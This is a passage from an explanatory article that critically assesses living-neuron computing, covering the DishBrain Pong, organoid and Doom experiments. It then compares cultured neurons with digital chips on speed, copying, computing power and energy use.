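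The encoder and decoder are ordinary software. If researchers keep both fixed, any improvement through learning has to come from the cells, but if the software also learns, it may account for some or all of the improvement.

The interface between the neurons and the electronics is coarse. Zhou and colleagues put up to 200,000 neurons on a chip with 60 electrodes, or roughly 3,000 neurons per electrode.

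### DishBrain plays Pong

The best-known experiment connected neurons to a simplified, one-player version of the arcade game Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) called the system DishBrain in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture, with the choice of electrode indicating the ball's height and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicating its distance. More firing in one "motor" area moved the paddle up, and more firing in another moved it down.

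Cells in a dish have no hunger or reward system, so the researchers needed another way to signal a miss. They used the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a co-author, which holds that neural systems act to keep their input predictable. The surprise of an input o is −log₂ p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the system assigns to it. An input with a probability of 1 in 2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10 bits. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes therefore delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received random pulses for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. If the principle holds, the culture should come to fire in ways that avoid the random pulses.

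The main experiment had 399 sessions of 20 minutes:

| What controlled the paddle | Sessions | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Neurons that received no signal about the ball | 42 | 20 cultures |
| A chip with nutrient fluid but no cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Random noise from a computer | 38 | 3 random seeds |

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Rallies became significantly longer only for the human and mouse neurons that received the ball signal, and by the end these cultures averaged longer rallies than all the controls. Kidney cells, which are electrically inactive, showed no improvement in a separate test.

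But the human neurons had started worse than the empty chip and the random noise, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. In the last fifteen minutes they had more long rallies (over three hits) than random noise, but not significantly more than the empty chip or the neurons without a ball signal.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback after a miss. Some cultures received random pulses, some received silence before the restart, and for others the ball bounced back and play continued. Only the cultures that received random pulses improved significantly during a session. The signal about the ball was therefore not enough to produce improvement, which also depended on the feedback after a miss.

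### Was it learning?

Thirty scientists objected to the paper in the same journal. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) describes a widespread negative reaction among scientists. Much of the dispute was about the word "sentience", which Kagan and colleagues had defined as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most readers take the word to mean the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. The Cortical Labs researchers replied that they had taken care not to oversell their work, and invited other scientists to help agree on definitions.

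The NESS (2022), a sceptics' society, argued on its blog that the cells had not played Pong, since a programmer could have displayed the same inputs and outputs as hundreds of other games. That is true, but it is also true of a computer program that plays Pong, which receives only numbers. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". A later review, *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, accepts that the cultures acquired goal-directed behaviour.

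The study lacked a control needed to show whether the cultures learned anything about the game. Researchers could record the feedback pulses from one culture's game and send them to a second culture, whose own hits and misses would not affect what it received. If the second culture improved as much, the pulses would be changing the cells without teaching them the task. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation differed between their control groups and suggest testing stimulation decoupled from the game in future work.

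The evidence for Friston's principle is weaker still. As the theory predicted, the cultures' firing became more disordered after random pulses, but it became even more disordered after silence. Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but not conclusive.

Cultures improved within minutes, but Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one day to the next. If the cells were learning, they seemed to relearn the task in every session.

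### Neurons against learning algorithms

Outperforming a chip with no neurons is a weak test, and Scientific American noted when the Pong paper appeared that algorithms from Google's DeepMind had mastered the game many years earlier. Cortical Labs and its academic partners responded with a claim about sample efficiency, which is how much a system learns from a given number of experiences. Habibollahi, Gaurav and colleagues addressed this in a 2022 workshop paper, *Biological neurons vs deep reinforcement learning*. Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues followed with a preprint, *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024), and Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues then published a longer, peer-reviewed version, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025).

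Researchers compared DishBrain with three methods of deep reinforcement learning. Deep Q-Network (DQN) estimates how much future reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) trains one part of the program to choose actions and another to estimate future reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) also adjusts its choices directly, but limits how much they can change in one update.

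The cultures played an average of 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, or about one every 17 seconds, including eight seconds for the random pulses and a pause after each miss. So Khajehnejad and colleagues gave each algorithm 70 rallies and repeated the training 150 times from different random starting points. The biological data came from 174 sessions with human neurons and 110 with mouse neurons. In the last fifteen minutes, the cultures had longer average rallies than all three algorithms. Results on some other measures were mixed, and one of the algorithms, A2C, beat the human neurons on long rallies in one version of the test.

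A program can play simulated Pong as fast as the processor can compute it, so for this comparison Khajehnejad and colleagues counted each algorithm's run of 70 rallies as 20 minutes of play. This removes the algorithms' ability to gain experience faster than real time. When the researchers let the algorithms continue for tens of thousands of rallies on an ordinary quad-core processor, all three overtook the cultures. A culture would need about 48 hours of continuous play to complete 10,000 rallies.

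Limiting the number of rallies makes sense for tasks where experience is hard to get, such as training a physical robot that can break. In a simulated game, a comparison with this limit shows only which system learns more from the first 70 tries.

Even on that question, the algorithms had handicaps. They received the game in three forms. The first was a 40 × 40 pixel image showing the difference between the two latest frames. The second gave the changes in the ball's and paddle's coordinates, which show how they are moving but not where they are. The third gave the ball's position on the screen but not the paddle's. According to Khajehnejad and colleagues, the cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle. A player with that information needs only a simple rule, such as "if the ball is higher, go up". For both coordinate versions, the researchers also used networks without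 hidden layers, which can learn only very simple rules.

Khajehnejad and colleagues varied the algorithms' settings, and the cultures still performed better. But they acknowledge in the preprint that other reinforcement-learning methods need fewer samples, and they left testing those for later work. They also tried a program based on Friston's theory, which learned faster than the standard algorithms. This supports the possibility that some of the neurons' efficiency comes from a procedure that software can copy.

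### Organoids as reservoirs and pupils

In *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence*, Cai, Ao and colleagues (2023) used a brain organoid for reservoir computing. They sent signals into the organoid and trained only a conventional program that read its activity. They called the system Brainoware.

A reservoir is any system whose state r depends on both its present input u and its own recent past:

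r(t) = F(u(t), r(t−1))

y(t) = W · r(t)

A program adjusts only the readout weights W, usually with simple statistics, and leaves F, here the organoid, untrained. This works because a complicated system spreads its input over many signals, so two inputs that are hard to tell apart at first may become easy to separate.

Cai and colleagues converted 240 recordings of Japanese vowels, spoken by eight men, into pulses. After two days of training, the system identified the speaker with about 78% accuracy, up from about 50%. When the researchers used a drug to block changes in the organoid's synapses, the improvement disappeared, which suggests that repeated stimulation had usefully altered the tissue.

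A reservoir doesn't have to be alive, however. In *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003), Fernando and Sojakka used ripples in a tank of water to tell a spoken "zero" from a spoken "one". To show that organoids are worth maintaining, Brainoware would have to outperform cheap non-living reservoirs as well as the same set-up without an organoid.

In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) connected mouse organoids to a simulated cart with a pole standing on it. The tissue's firing pushed the cart left or right, and the aim was to keep the pole from falling. When performance dropped, the computer delivered a burst of training pulses. Most organoids performed better when a reinforcement-learning program chose which electrodes to stimulate than when the choice was random or there were no training pulses.

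This experiment is stronger than the Pong study in one respect, because its comparison with random pulses shows that the choice of pulses mattered, not just their presence. The comparison also shows that the tissue depended on digital help, since organoids did worse without the artificial teacher, which learned by trial and error which pulses worked.

### How much of Doom did the neurons play?

In early 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of its CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 shooting game. The character wandered about, shot at enemies and died often. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, describes the behaviour as "adaptive, real-time goal-directed learning" in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. The chip in the video held 200,000 neurons, but a CL1 can hold about 800,000, which may be why the press gives both numbers.

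The demonstration came out of a hackathon that Cortical Labs organised with Stanford University. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, built the system by pairing the neurons with a standard learning algorithm. According to Spichak, Kagan presents it as an example of what people with little experience can build on the platform in seven to ten days.

The algorithm makes this result harder to interpret than the Pong result. In DishBrain, the software that translated between the game and the cells stayed the same, but here a digital component was also learning. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, point out that when both sides can adapt, it is hard to explain why performance improved. The algorithm might learn to play well with whatever signals the cells produce, even if the cells learn nothing.

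Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm without the neurons and takes this as a sign that the cells contributed to learning. But the magazine gives no scores or number of runs, so readers can't tell from the report how large the contribution was or whether the result could have been chance.

A higher score would not settle whether the neurons had learned the game either. They could help as an untrained reservoir, or their irregular firing could make the algorithm try more varied actions. Researchers could check by replacing the live signals with random spikes or a recording from another session, while keeping the rest of the system the same. If the score did not change, it would not depend on learning by the cells. The video shows that a programmer can include neurons in the control loop of a complex game, but it is weak evidence that neurons can learn to play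 one.

### Thirteen hundred ways to stimulate a culture

In May 2026, Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe published a much more systematic study by Zhou and colleagues. They argued that earlier researchers had mostly guessed how to stimulate the cells. They tested 1,296 combinations of pulse strength, frequency and timing, using 26 cultures and over 4,000 hours of interaction.

The task was far simpler than Doom. A simulated agent searched for food on a 6 × 6 grid and could go forward, turn left or turn right. Its sensor had only three readings, depending on whether food smelled strongest to the left, straight ahead, or somewhere to the right or behind. The encoder turned each reading into a pulse rate, for example 4, 32 or 60 pulses per second, and always sent the pulses to the same group of electrodes. The decoder compared firing in three other areas, one for each action.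 To succeed, a culture had to respond to each pulse rate by firing most in the correct area.

Zhou and colleagues first tried all 1,296 settings on 16 cultures, then tested the best 64 on another ten. Twelve settings gave consistent improvement. Random choice would be correct 33% of the time. In the best 1% of results, the share of correct actions rose from 39% in the first short episode to 53% in the fifth. In the best 10%, it rose from 35% to 42%.

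The researchers also compared the cultures with a small DQN, after trying around 9,500 configurations to find good settings. With the same number of interactions, the best cultures scored 18 to 25% higher than the best DQNs. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. This comparison is fairer than the Pong one because the researchers optimised the DQN for the short training period. However, a computer program with three instructions would solve the task without any training.

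The main weakness of these comparisons is that Zhou and colleagues chose the results by their scores. If a thousand people guess coin tosses, the best 1% will look talented. The researchers selected the best DQN results in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, but selecting this way favours whichever group varies more, and living cultures vary a lot.

The controls do not fully remove the problem. A chip without cells chose correctly less than 10% of the time. This is well below chance, so it shows that the software needs spikes to work with, but not that the spikes reflect learning. In another control, the researchers changed which area stood for which action in recordings of the best runs. The improvement disappeared on average, but it would also have disappeared if those runs had scored well by luck. When they swapped only left and right, the share of correct actions still rose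 from 33% to 41%. Most of the improvement had come from going forward at the right moment, and the cultures had not mastered all three actions.

Settings found on one set of cultures also worked on others, which is the best evidence that the effect is real. An independent group could test the effect by running the twelve winning settings on new cultures and reporting every run.

### Short lives and fresh starts

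A CL1 can keep its neurons alive for up to six months. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues at FinalSpark reported in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (2024) that their organoids could last more than 100 days. Replacements also need time to mature, about three months for Zhou and colleagues' neurons and, according to Spichak, about a year for organoids.

When a culture dies, what it has learned is lost, because nobody knows how to copy a skill from one living network to another. Zhou and colleagues could transfer the stimulation settings to new cultures, but each culture still had to learn the task from the beginning. This hardly matters for Pong, since the cells improve within minutes, but it would matter a great deal for a skill that takes months to teach. Thomas Hartung, one of the founders of organoid intelligence, told Spichak that a biocomputer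 that learns might need several years of training, as people do. The cells do not currently live that long.

Cultures also differ from one another. Neurons settle unevenly on the chip, and in the Pong experiments, cultures whose activity was too lopsided between the two motor areas did no better than the controls. The way the cells connect also matters. *Application of Hierarchical Dissociated Neural Network in Closed-Loop Hybrid System* describes an earlier experiment in which cultures steered a robot towards objects. Only cultures with a particular structure became faster with training, and in one example the search time fell from 360 to 279 seconds. Randomly connected cultures did not show the expected improvement.

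Kagan does not claim that neurons will do everything better. He told Scientific American that a pocket calculator beats him at long division, but that the best reinforcement-learning AI is worse than a person at finding a way to make tea in a stranger's house. He calls biological computing "a new tool in the intelligence toolbox". But the tea example is about a person with a body and years of experience, and a layer of cortical cells in a dish can't do that task either.

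### Renting neurons and testing drugs

FinalSpark has concentrated on giving other scientists access to living neurons. Since 2023, researchers have been able to use its Neuroplatform over the internet, writing Python programs that stimulate the organoids electrically or chemically and record the response. Nine universities received free access. FinalSpark also connected the platform to an LLM that designs and runs experiments, and Fred Jordan told Spichak that the quality was similar to that of research done with the same tools in the usual way. Hartung thinks that remote access is a good way to become familiar with such systems, but that systematic experiments still have to be done in person.

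These platforms matter because training, Jordan's biggest challenge, remains unsolved. By 2024 FinalSpark had used over 1,000 organoids and collected more than 18 terabytes of data, but running many experiments does not by itself produce a reliable way to train a culture.

The companies can also use neurons to test drugs, which doesn't require competing with chips. Kagan says that 93% to 99% of clinical trials of neuropsychiatric drugs fail, depending on how one counts, and argues that cells respond differently to drugs when performing a task. In *Drug treatment alters performance in a neural microphysiological system of information processing* (2025), Watmuff, Habibollahi and colleagues, also from Cortical Labs, gave three epilepsy drugs to overactive human neurons. All three changed the cells' firing, but only carbamazepine, at a high dose, significantly improved their performance at Pong,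 a difference that measuring firing alone would have missed.

The culture is useful to a drug company because it is made of human cells, so a faster chip can't replace it. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark could therefore build a lasting business on living neurons even if no one ever uses them to run AI.

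## Neurons and chips compared on speed, energy and copying

Unlike a drug company, a company that runs AI can use any material that does the job. To replace chips in AI, living neurons would have to be faster, cheaper to run, easier to reproduce or able to do more computing. Chips are much faster and much easier to copy. There is a good case that neurons use less energy, but it is much weaker when the energy used by the machine that keeps them alive is included.

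### Speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have over biological ones. The research project AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, 10 million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres a second.

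Slow signals limit the size of a brain. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most 60 centimetres across, because that is how far a nerve impulse travels in 5 milliseconds. An electronic system with the same time limit could be as large as a dwarf planet. Slow firing also limits how many steps a brain can take in sequence. Bostrom estimates that anything a person does in under a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, and many useful algorithms need far more.

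*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a more cautious comparison, assuming that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation. Chips would still be about 10,000 times as fast.

But a chip that runs an LLM needs far more than a thousand operations for each word, and it has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a comparison of brains and AI hardware from Argonne National Laboratory, gives an H100's memory speed as up to 3.3 terabytes a second. At that speed, reading 10 billion weights of one byte each takes about 3 milliseconds, during which a 2-gigahertz clock ticks 6 million times. People speak at about 200 words a minute, which at two tokens per word is one token every 150 milliseconds. So the model produces text about 50 times as fast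 as a person talks, rather than 10 million times. For a model that fills the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, reading the weights takes 24 milliseconds and the advantage falls to about six times, although engineers can recover some of it by splitting the model over several chips.

The relative speed of people and models depends heavily on the task. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about seven hours to read a 100,000-word novel, while an LLM with a large enough context window can process it in about a minute. By contrast, Google DeepMind's systems spent up to three days on the hard reasoning problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, for which students had two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later, a version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard within the students' time limit. It was much faster than its predecessors but not clearly faster than a talented teenager,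 because such models do an enormous amount of intermediate work to reach a proof.

None of this helps living neurons much, since a culture has a brain's slow components but not its organisation. At the lowest pulse rate in the Pong experiment, 4 per second, the culture had to wait a quarter of a second for the next pulse, and the small model above could produce about 80 tokens in that time. Better electronics won't change this, because the delay comes from the cells and from the way programmers encode signals for them. *CL API* (Hogan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026), Cortical Labs' description of the CL1's programming interface, reports that the device can already start stimulating the cells 80 to 120 microseconds after a command.

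Speed matters most when a machine can practise in simulation or work through a long calculation, and much of AI development consists of such work. It matters less for a robot that picks up cups, because the physical task sets the pace and neurons are fast enough to keep up.

### Copying, and how copies pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton contrasts "immortal" digital software with what he calls "mortal computation". *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his original definition, in which the learned values "are only useful for that specific hardware instance". Ordinary software isn't tied to one chip because chip makers agree on an instruction set, a fixed list of commands that every chip in a given family carries out with the same result, however its circuits are laid out.

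Hinton hopes to save energy by using the physics of the circuit to calculate. A digital chip adds two numbers by switching many transistors, whereas in an analog circuit two currents add together when they flow into one wire. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), letting the physics do the calculation is the only way to gain efficiency at the hardware level. However, no two analog chips are manufactured exactly alike, so what one learns does not fit another. The same is true of neurons, which also differ from one another.

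Identical copies of a digital model can also learn together. Suppose N copies start with the same weights. Each reads different data and works out its own gradient g, the list of changes in the error that small changes in the weights would cause. The copies exchange these lists and all make the same adjustment:

w ← w − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

If three copies of a model have a weight of 0.50 and compute gradients of 2, −1 and 5 from different batches of data, the average gradient is 2. With a step size of 0.1, every copy changes the weight to 0.50 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.30. If the batches are equally large, one machine processing all three would have made the same change. Each copy's weight now reflects the data the other copies processed, and because the copies are still identical, they can repeat the process.

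The method works only if a given weight does the same job in every copy. If two networks are trained separately to recognise animals, unit 1 might respond to cats and unit 2 to dogs in one network, and the reverse in the other. Both networks work, but averaging their weights would give two units that respond partly to each animal. Living cultures don't have matching units, because their neurons grow their own connections.

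In a lecture announced in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton said that averaging makes digital models "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they synchronise. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that human speech conveys around 10 bits a second. At that rate, a person would have to talk for about 3,000 years to convey a trillion bits.

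That overstates the difference in useful knowledge, because much of what the copies exchange is redundant or noise. Averaging reduces the random error in a gradient only with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred copies cut it to a tenth. Beyond some point, adding copies hardly speeds up learning. The copies also pool what they learn mainly during training. Millions of copies of a chatbot may be running at once, but their weights are frozen, so none learns from the others' conversations until the company retrains the model. Models of different designs can't average their weights.

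Where averaging is impossible, one system can still learn by imitating another's outputs. Hinton suggests this as the way to pass knowledge from an old analog computer to a new one, and calls the process "slow and painful". Engineers do it routinely between digital models, whose outputs they can record in any quantity. It would be harder with neurons, because the same pulse can produce different firing from one trial to the next. Hogan and colleagues list "deterministic biological responses" among the things their interface does not guarantee.

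A company that wants a thousand trained cultures has to train each one separately, then train replacements when they die. This might be acceptable for a sensor that performs one simple task, but it would be a severe handicap for a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, even if each culture learned faster than a digital model.

### How much computing a brain does

Advocates of living neurons could reply that speed and copying matter less if each neuron does far more than a transistor. Nobody can simply count a brain's operations, since it isn't a digital computer. Joe Carlsmith, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how many operations a digital computer would need to do what a brain does. One of his methods starts from the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one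 another:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals a second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second

He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough with the right software, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10%. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ at its peak. Matching a brain could therefore take one such chip, a hundred at the top of the formula's range, or more than a million in the unlikely case. This range includes both Steven Byrnes's guess that a single gaming GPU could run a human-level mind and the opposite view that even a large cluster is too small.

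Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs told Scientific American that a transistor has "first-order complexity", a simple 0 or 1, while a neuron has at least third-order complexity because it can hold three or more interacting, changing states at once. This is true of single components, but an artificial neuron is a set of instructions that can run anywhere on a chip, not a single transistor. Software can track as many interacting states as memory allows. Third-order behaviour doesn't require cells, either. *Third-order nanocircuit elements for neuromorphic engineering* (Kumar, Williams and Wang, 2020) describes a tiny electronic component with that property. Hogan and colleagues cite this paper when they describe what neurons can do and conventional computers can't.

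Kagan's point is stronger as a claim about how much computation it takes to match a neuron. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) found that an artificial network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron well. If intelligence depends on all of that detail, matching a brain would take far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second. But if most of the detail serves to keep a cell alive or to make unreliable parts work together, a chip can leave it out. LLMs already do a good deal of intellectual work with units that only multiply, add and apply a simple function, so at least some human abilities don't depend on the extra detail.

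The brain's advantage in memory is easier to measure. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the number of synapses by 4.7 bits each and gets 59 to 590 terabytes. The most memory on any of the 170 AI processors in a survey was 288 gigabytes. The brain also stores this information in the synapses that use it, while a GPU has to move weights back and forth. *Brain performance in TEPS*, an older estimate from AI Impacts, put the brain's internal communication within a factor of ten of the supercomputers of the time, but renting enough hardware to match it would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

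Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, judging by how much people seem to remember. That is less than a millionth of the upper figure, which describes how many states the synapses could take. Data centres also link thousands of processors, so no single chip has to hold everything.

### Where "a million times more efficient" comes from

Energy is the strongest argument for biological computing. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while one H100 chip draws 700. Stan reports FinalSpark's claim that its processors use around a million times less energy than digital chips. Feng Guo, who helped develop Brainoware, told Scientific American that silicon with computing power similar to a brain's would need at least a million times as much energy.

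A million times 20 watts is 20 megawatts, about what one of the world's largest supercomputers draws. Fred Jordan of FinalSpark makes the reasoning explicit in *You Can Now Buy a Computer Made of Human Brain Cells* (Blackwell, 2026), where he says that simulating a human brain would take the output of a nuclear power plant. A typical reactor produces about a billion watts, which would make the ratio 50 million. Jordan is comparing a brain with a digital simulation of a brain, and simulating one machine on another nearly always wastes energy. The same reasoning would make silicon over a million times more efficient than neurons, because a person's brain uses about 1,200 joules during a minute of long division, while a solar-powered calculator needs less than a thousandth of a joule for the same problem.

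Blackwell, writing on a little-known technology site, bases the claim on different figures: about 10 "attowatts" per operation for a synapse and about 10 picojoules per switch for a transistor. Watts measure power and joules measure energy, so the two can't be compared directly. If the first unit should be attojoules, the ratio is a million, but both numbers look wrong. At 10 picojoules a switch, an H100 drawing 700 watts could switch each of its 80 billion transistors fewer than 900 times a second, yet its clock runs at over a billion cycles a second. Ten picojoules might suit a whole arithmetic operation on an older chip.

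Olin-Ammentorp calculates the energy used by a synaptic signal from measurements of the whole brain. The brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, its neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, and it runs on 20 watts, which works out to 3.5 to 35 trillion signals per joule. Each signal therefore uses 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules, thousands of times more than 10 attojoules. An H100 at its peak uses about 0.7 picojoules per operation, so by this count the brain is 2 to 24 times as efficient. Some chips that calculate with lower-precision numbers have already reached the lower end of the brain's estimated range.

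Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that a synaptic signal and a multiplication aren't the same thing. If one signal does the work of a hundred multiplications, the brain's advantage grows to between 200 and 2,400 times. Chips also rarely run at their peak. One can therefore argue for a large advantage, but reaching a factor of a million requires either very generous assumptions about what a synapse does or a task in which the chip has to simulate a synapse.

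### Energy for the same words

Another way to compare them is by energy per piece of finished work. A talking person's brain uses about 20 watts, which at 200 words a minute is 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with public measurements of 12 LLMs on Nvidia's data-centre chips and found that the models used significantly less energy per word.

The result depends on batching, which means answering many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token roughly as

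E(b) ≈ m + k / b

where b is the number of requests that the chip processes together, k is the energy it takes to move the weights through memory once, and m is the extra energy for each request. With one user, that user pays for all of k. For the model that fills an H100's memory, 24 milliseconds at 700 watts come to about 17 joules per token, or 34 per word, well above the brain's 6. If 30 users share the cost, it falls to about 1 joule per word plus the extra energy for each request. But users then wait longer between tokens, and a robot working alone has nobody to share with. A brain is efficient with a batch of one, which is a real advantage outside the data centre.

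Words are also a rough measure, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a short answer, and people write careful prose much more slowly than they chat. The brain also sees, hears and regulates the body while a person talks. Comparing by words is still fairer than comparing a brain with its own simulation, and it provides no evidence of a millionfold difference.

The brain's energy advantage is clearer in learning. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body, at 100 watts, because people learn by moving and sensing. Over 25 years that comes to about 22 million watt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a model with only 10 billion weights. The largest models take billions of watt-hours. A model that took a billion watt-hours to train used as much energy as bringing 46 people to the age of 25. But a trained model can be copied any number of times without repeating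 the training, whereas each person has to learn individually, as would each living culture.

### Counting the whole machine

The energy comparison so far has used brains, which have bodies that evolved to support them. The CL1 instead uses pumps, gas mixing, heating and filters. In *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (2025), Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues write that long-term cultures need a steady flow of nutrients, waste removal, oxygen and stable acidity. At the time, no commercial system combined all the features needed.

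The power figures come mostly from the press. Cortical Labs' product page advertises the CL1 as "Low power, to the extreme" but gives no figure in watts. ChannelLife reported at the launch that a rack of 30 units needs 850 to 1,000 watts, or 28 to 33 watts per unit, which is close to the 25 watts the company gave in 2026. Some journalists mistook the rack's figure for a single unit's, an error that had to be corrected in Stan's article. Chief executive Hon Weng Chong said that a CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator, according to The Business Times' *Human brain cells run new data centres in Singapore, Melbourne*. That can't be true of a 25-watt machine, though it might be true of the cells alone, since 200,000 neurons using power at the brain's rate would need about 50 millionths of a watt.

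Blackwell divides the rack's 1,000 watts by 6 million neurons and compares the power per neuron with the brain's. The result depends on the number of neurons per unit, on which sources disagree. IO+ uses the higher figure, 800,000 per unit, to estimate 16 million neurons for the 20 units in Singapore.

| What is counted | Power | Neurons | Power per neuron | Multiple of the brain's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
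| Human brain | 20 W | 86 billion | 0.23 nanowatts | 1 |
| Whole human body | 100 W | 86 billion | 1.2 nanowatts | 5 |
| One CL1 with 800,000 neurons | 25 W | 800,000 | 31 microwatts | 130,000 |
| 20 units, if their rack draws 1,000 W | 1,000 W | 16 million | 63 microwatts | 270,000 |
| 30 units with 200,000 neurons each | 1,000 W | 6 million | 170 microwatts | 720,000 |

By any of these counts, the support equipment cancels a 100,000-fold advantage, and by the last it cancels nearly all of a million-fold one. By comparison, including the rest of the body multiplies the brain's power use by only five.

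Power per neuron measures overhead, not useful work. A machine whose neurons each used a lot of power could still be efficient if a few of them did a great deal, but a CL1's neurons so far do very little. A low total doesn't prove efficiency either. Stan notes that an AI rack can draw over 100 kilowatts, a hundred times as much as the biological one, but that means little without the missing benchmark. Hogan and colleagues say that neurons need a fraction of a percent of the power and data that AI systems require. One of the two papers they cite for this is the company's own Pong comparison, whose main result concerns the number of rallies.

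### What gets cheaper with scale

The present overhead comes partly from small size. Every CL1 has its own touchscreen, computer and pumps, which a larger machine could share among more neurons. Heating should also take less energy per cell, because a large container has less surface for its volume and so loses less heat. With enough cells, their own heat would help keep them warm, and eventually the excess would have to be removed. If Cortical Labs put ten times as many neurons into a unit and still needed 25 watts, the power per neuron would drop by 90%.

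More living cells need more nutrients and oxygen, which are cheap but become harder to deliver. Oxygen spreads through only a fraction of a millimetre of tissue, so large organoids without blood vessels tend to die at the centre. Flat layers avoid this problem but take up more area. At 200,000 neurons per chip, 86 billion neurons would cover 430,000 chips.

The electronics must also grow with the number of neurons, unless engineers accept fewer channels per neuron. A CL1 records from 64 channels 25,000 times a second, with about 3,100 neurons per channel. At that ratio, 86 billion neurons would need about 27 million channels, and conventional chips would have to process nearly 700 billion measurements a second. A system of this size might do most of its computing inside the tissue and exchange only a few signals with the outside, as a person does through the eyes and muscles, but nobody yet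 knows how to train tissue to work that way.

### Nineteen doublings, as an illustration

A culture of 200,000 neurons would have to grow 430,000-fold, or double about 19 times, to match the 86 billion in a human brain. If the number doubled every year from 2026, it would reach that size in 2045, and if it doubled every two years, in about 2064. These dates show the size of the gap and aren't forecasts, because there is no trend to extend. By Blackwell's account, the Pong cultures of 2022 already had about 800,000 cells, as many as the highest figure for a CL1 today, so the number of neurons per culture hasn't doubled since then.

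Cortical Labs is growing by adding units instead. The Business Times reports plans for 120 in Melbourne and up to 1,000 in Singapore. A thousand units with 800,000 neurons each would contain 800 million neurons, around eleven times as many as a mouse's brain. But the neurons would be in a thousand separate cultures that communicate through cables and software.

Even in a single piece of tissue, neuron count alone wouldn't be enough. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people. A honeybee has about 960,000, only slightly more than the larger figure for a CL1, yet it finds flowers kilometres away and returns to its hive, while the best cultures in the Honda study chose correctly among three actions about half the time. The bee's neurons form circuits that evolution shaped for these tasks, and they connect to eyes, wings and a body. The 19 doublings would supply only the material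 for a brain, and researchers would still have to work out how to organise it.

### What physics allows and what engineers can reach

The human brain shows that physics allows general intelligence on 20 watts, and nothing in physics requires it to be made of cells. Erasing one bit of information takes at least k·T·ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A synaptic signal uses about 10 million to 100 million times as much, and an operation on an H100 uses over 200 million times as much. Each handles several bits, so its true minimum is higher, but both have plenty of room for improvement. Bostrom expects the ultimate limits of digital hardware to be far beyond those of biology.

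Digital chips will keep improving while engineers develop biological computers. Olin-Ammentorp extends current trends and finds that a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic signal within about a decade. If chips doubled their operations per joule every two years until 2045, they would improve about 700-fold. That rate is an assumption, and shrinking transistors may not sustain it. But a neuron culture that reached the size of a brain in 2045 would have to compete with the chips available then rather than with an H100.

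Silicon might fall behind on memory. Olin-Ammentorp thinks engineers inspired by biology should focus less on more efficient multiplication, which the chip industry already pursues, and more on placing dense memory beside the computation, learning on the spot, and avoiding conversion between analog and digital signals. Engineers could build all three in silicon or other non-living materials. Such a machine might lose some of the ease of copying that makes digital models so useful, but it wouldn't need nutrients as living neurons do.

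## Past predictions that new hardware would replace silicon

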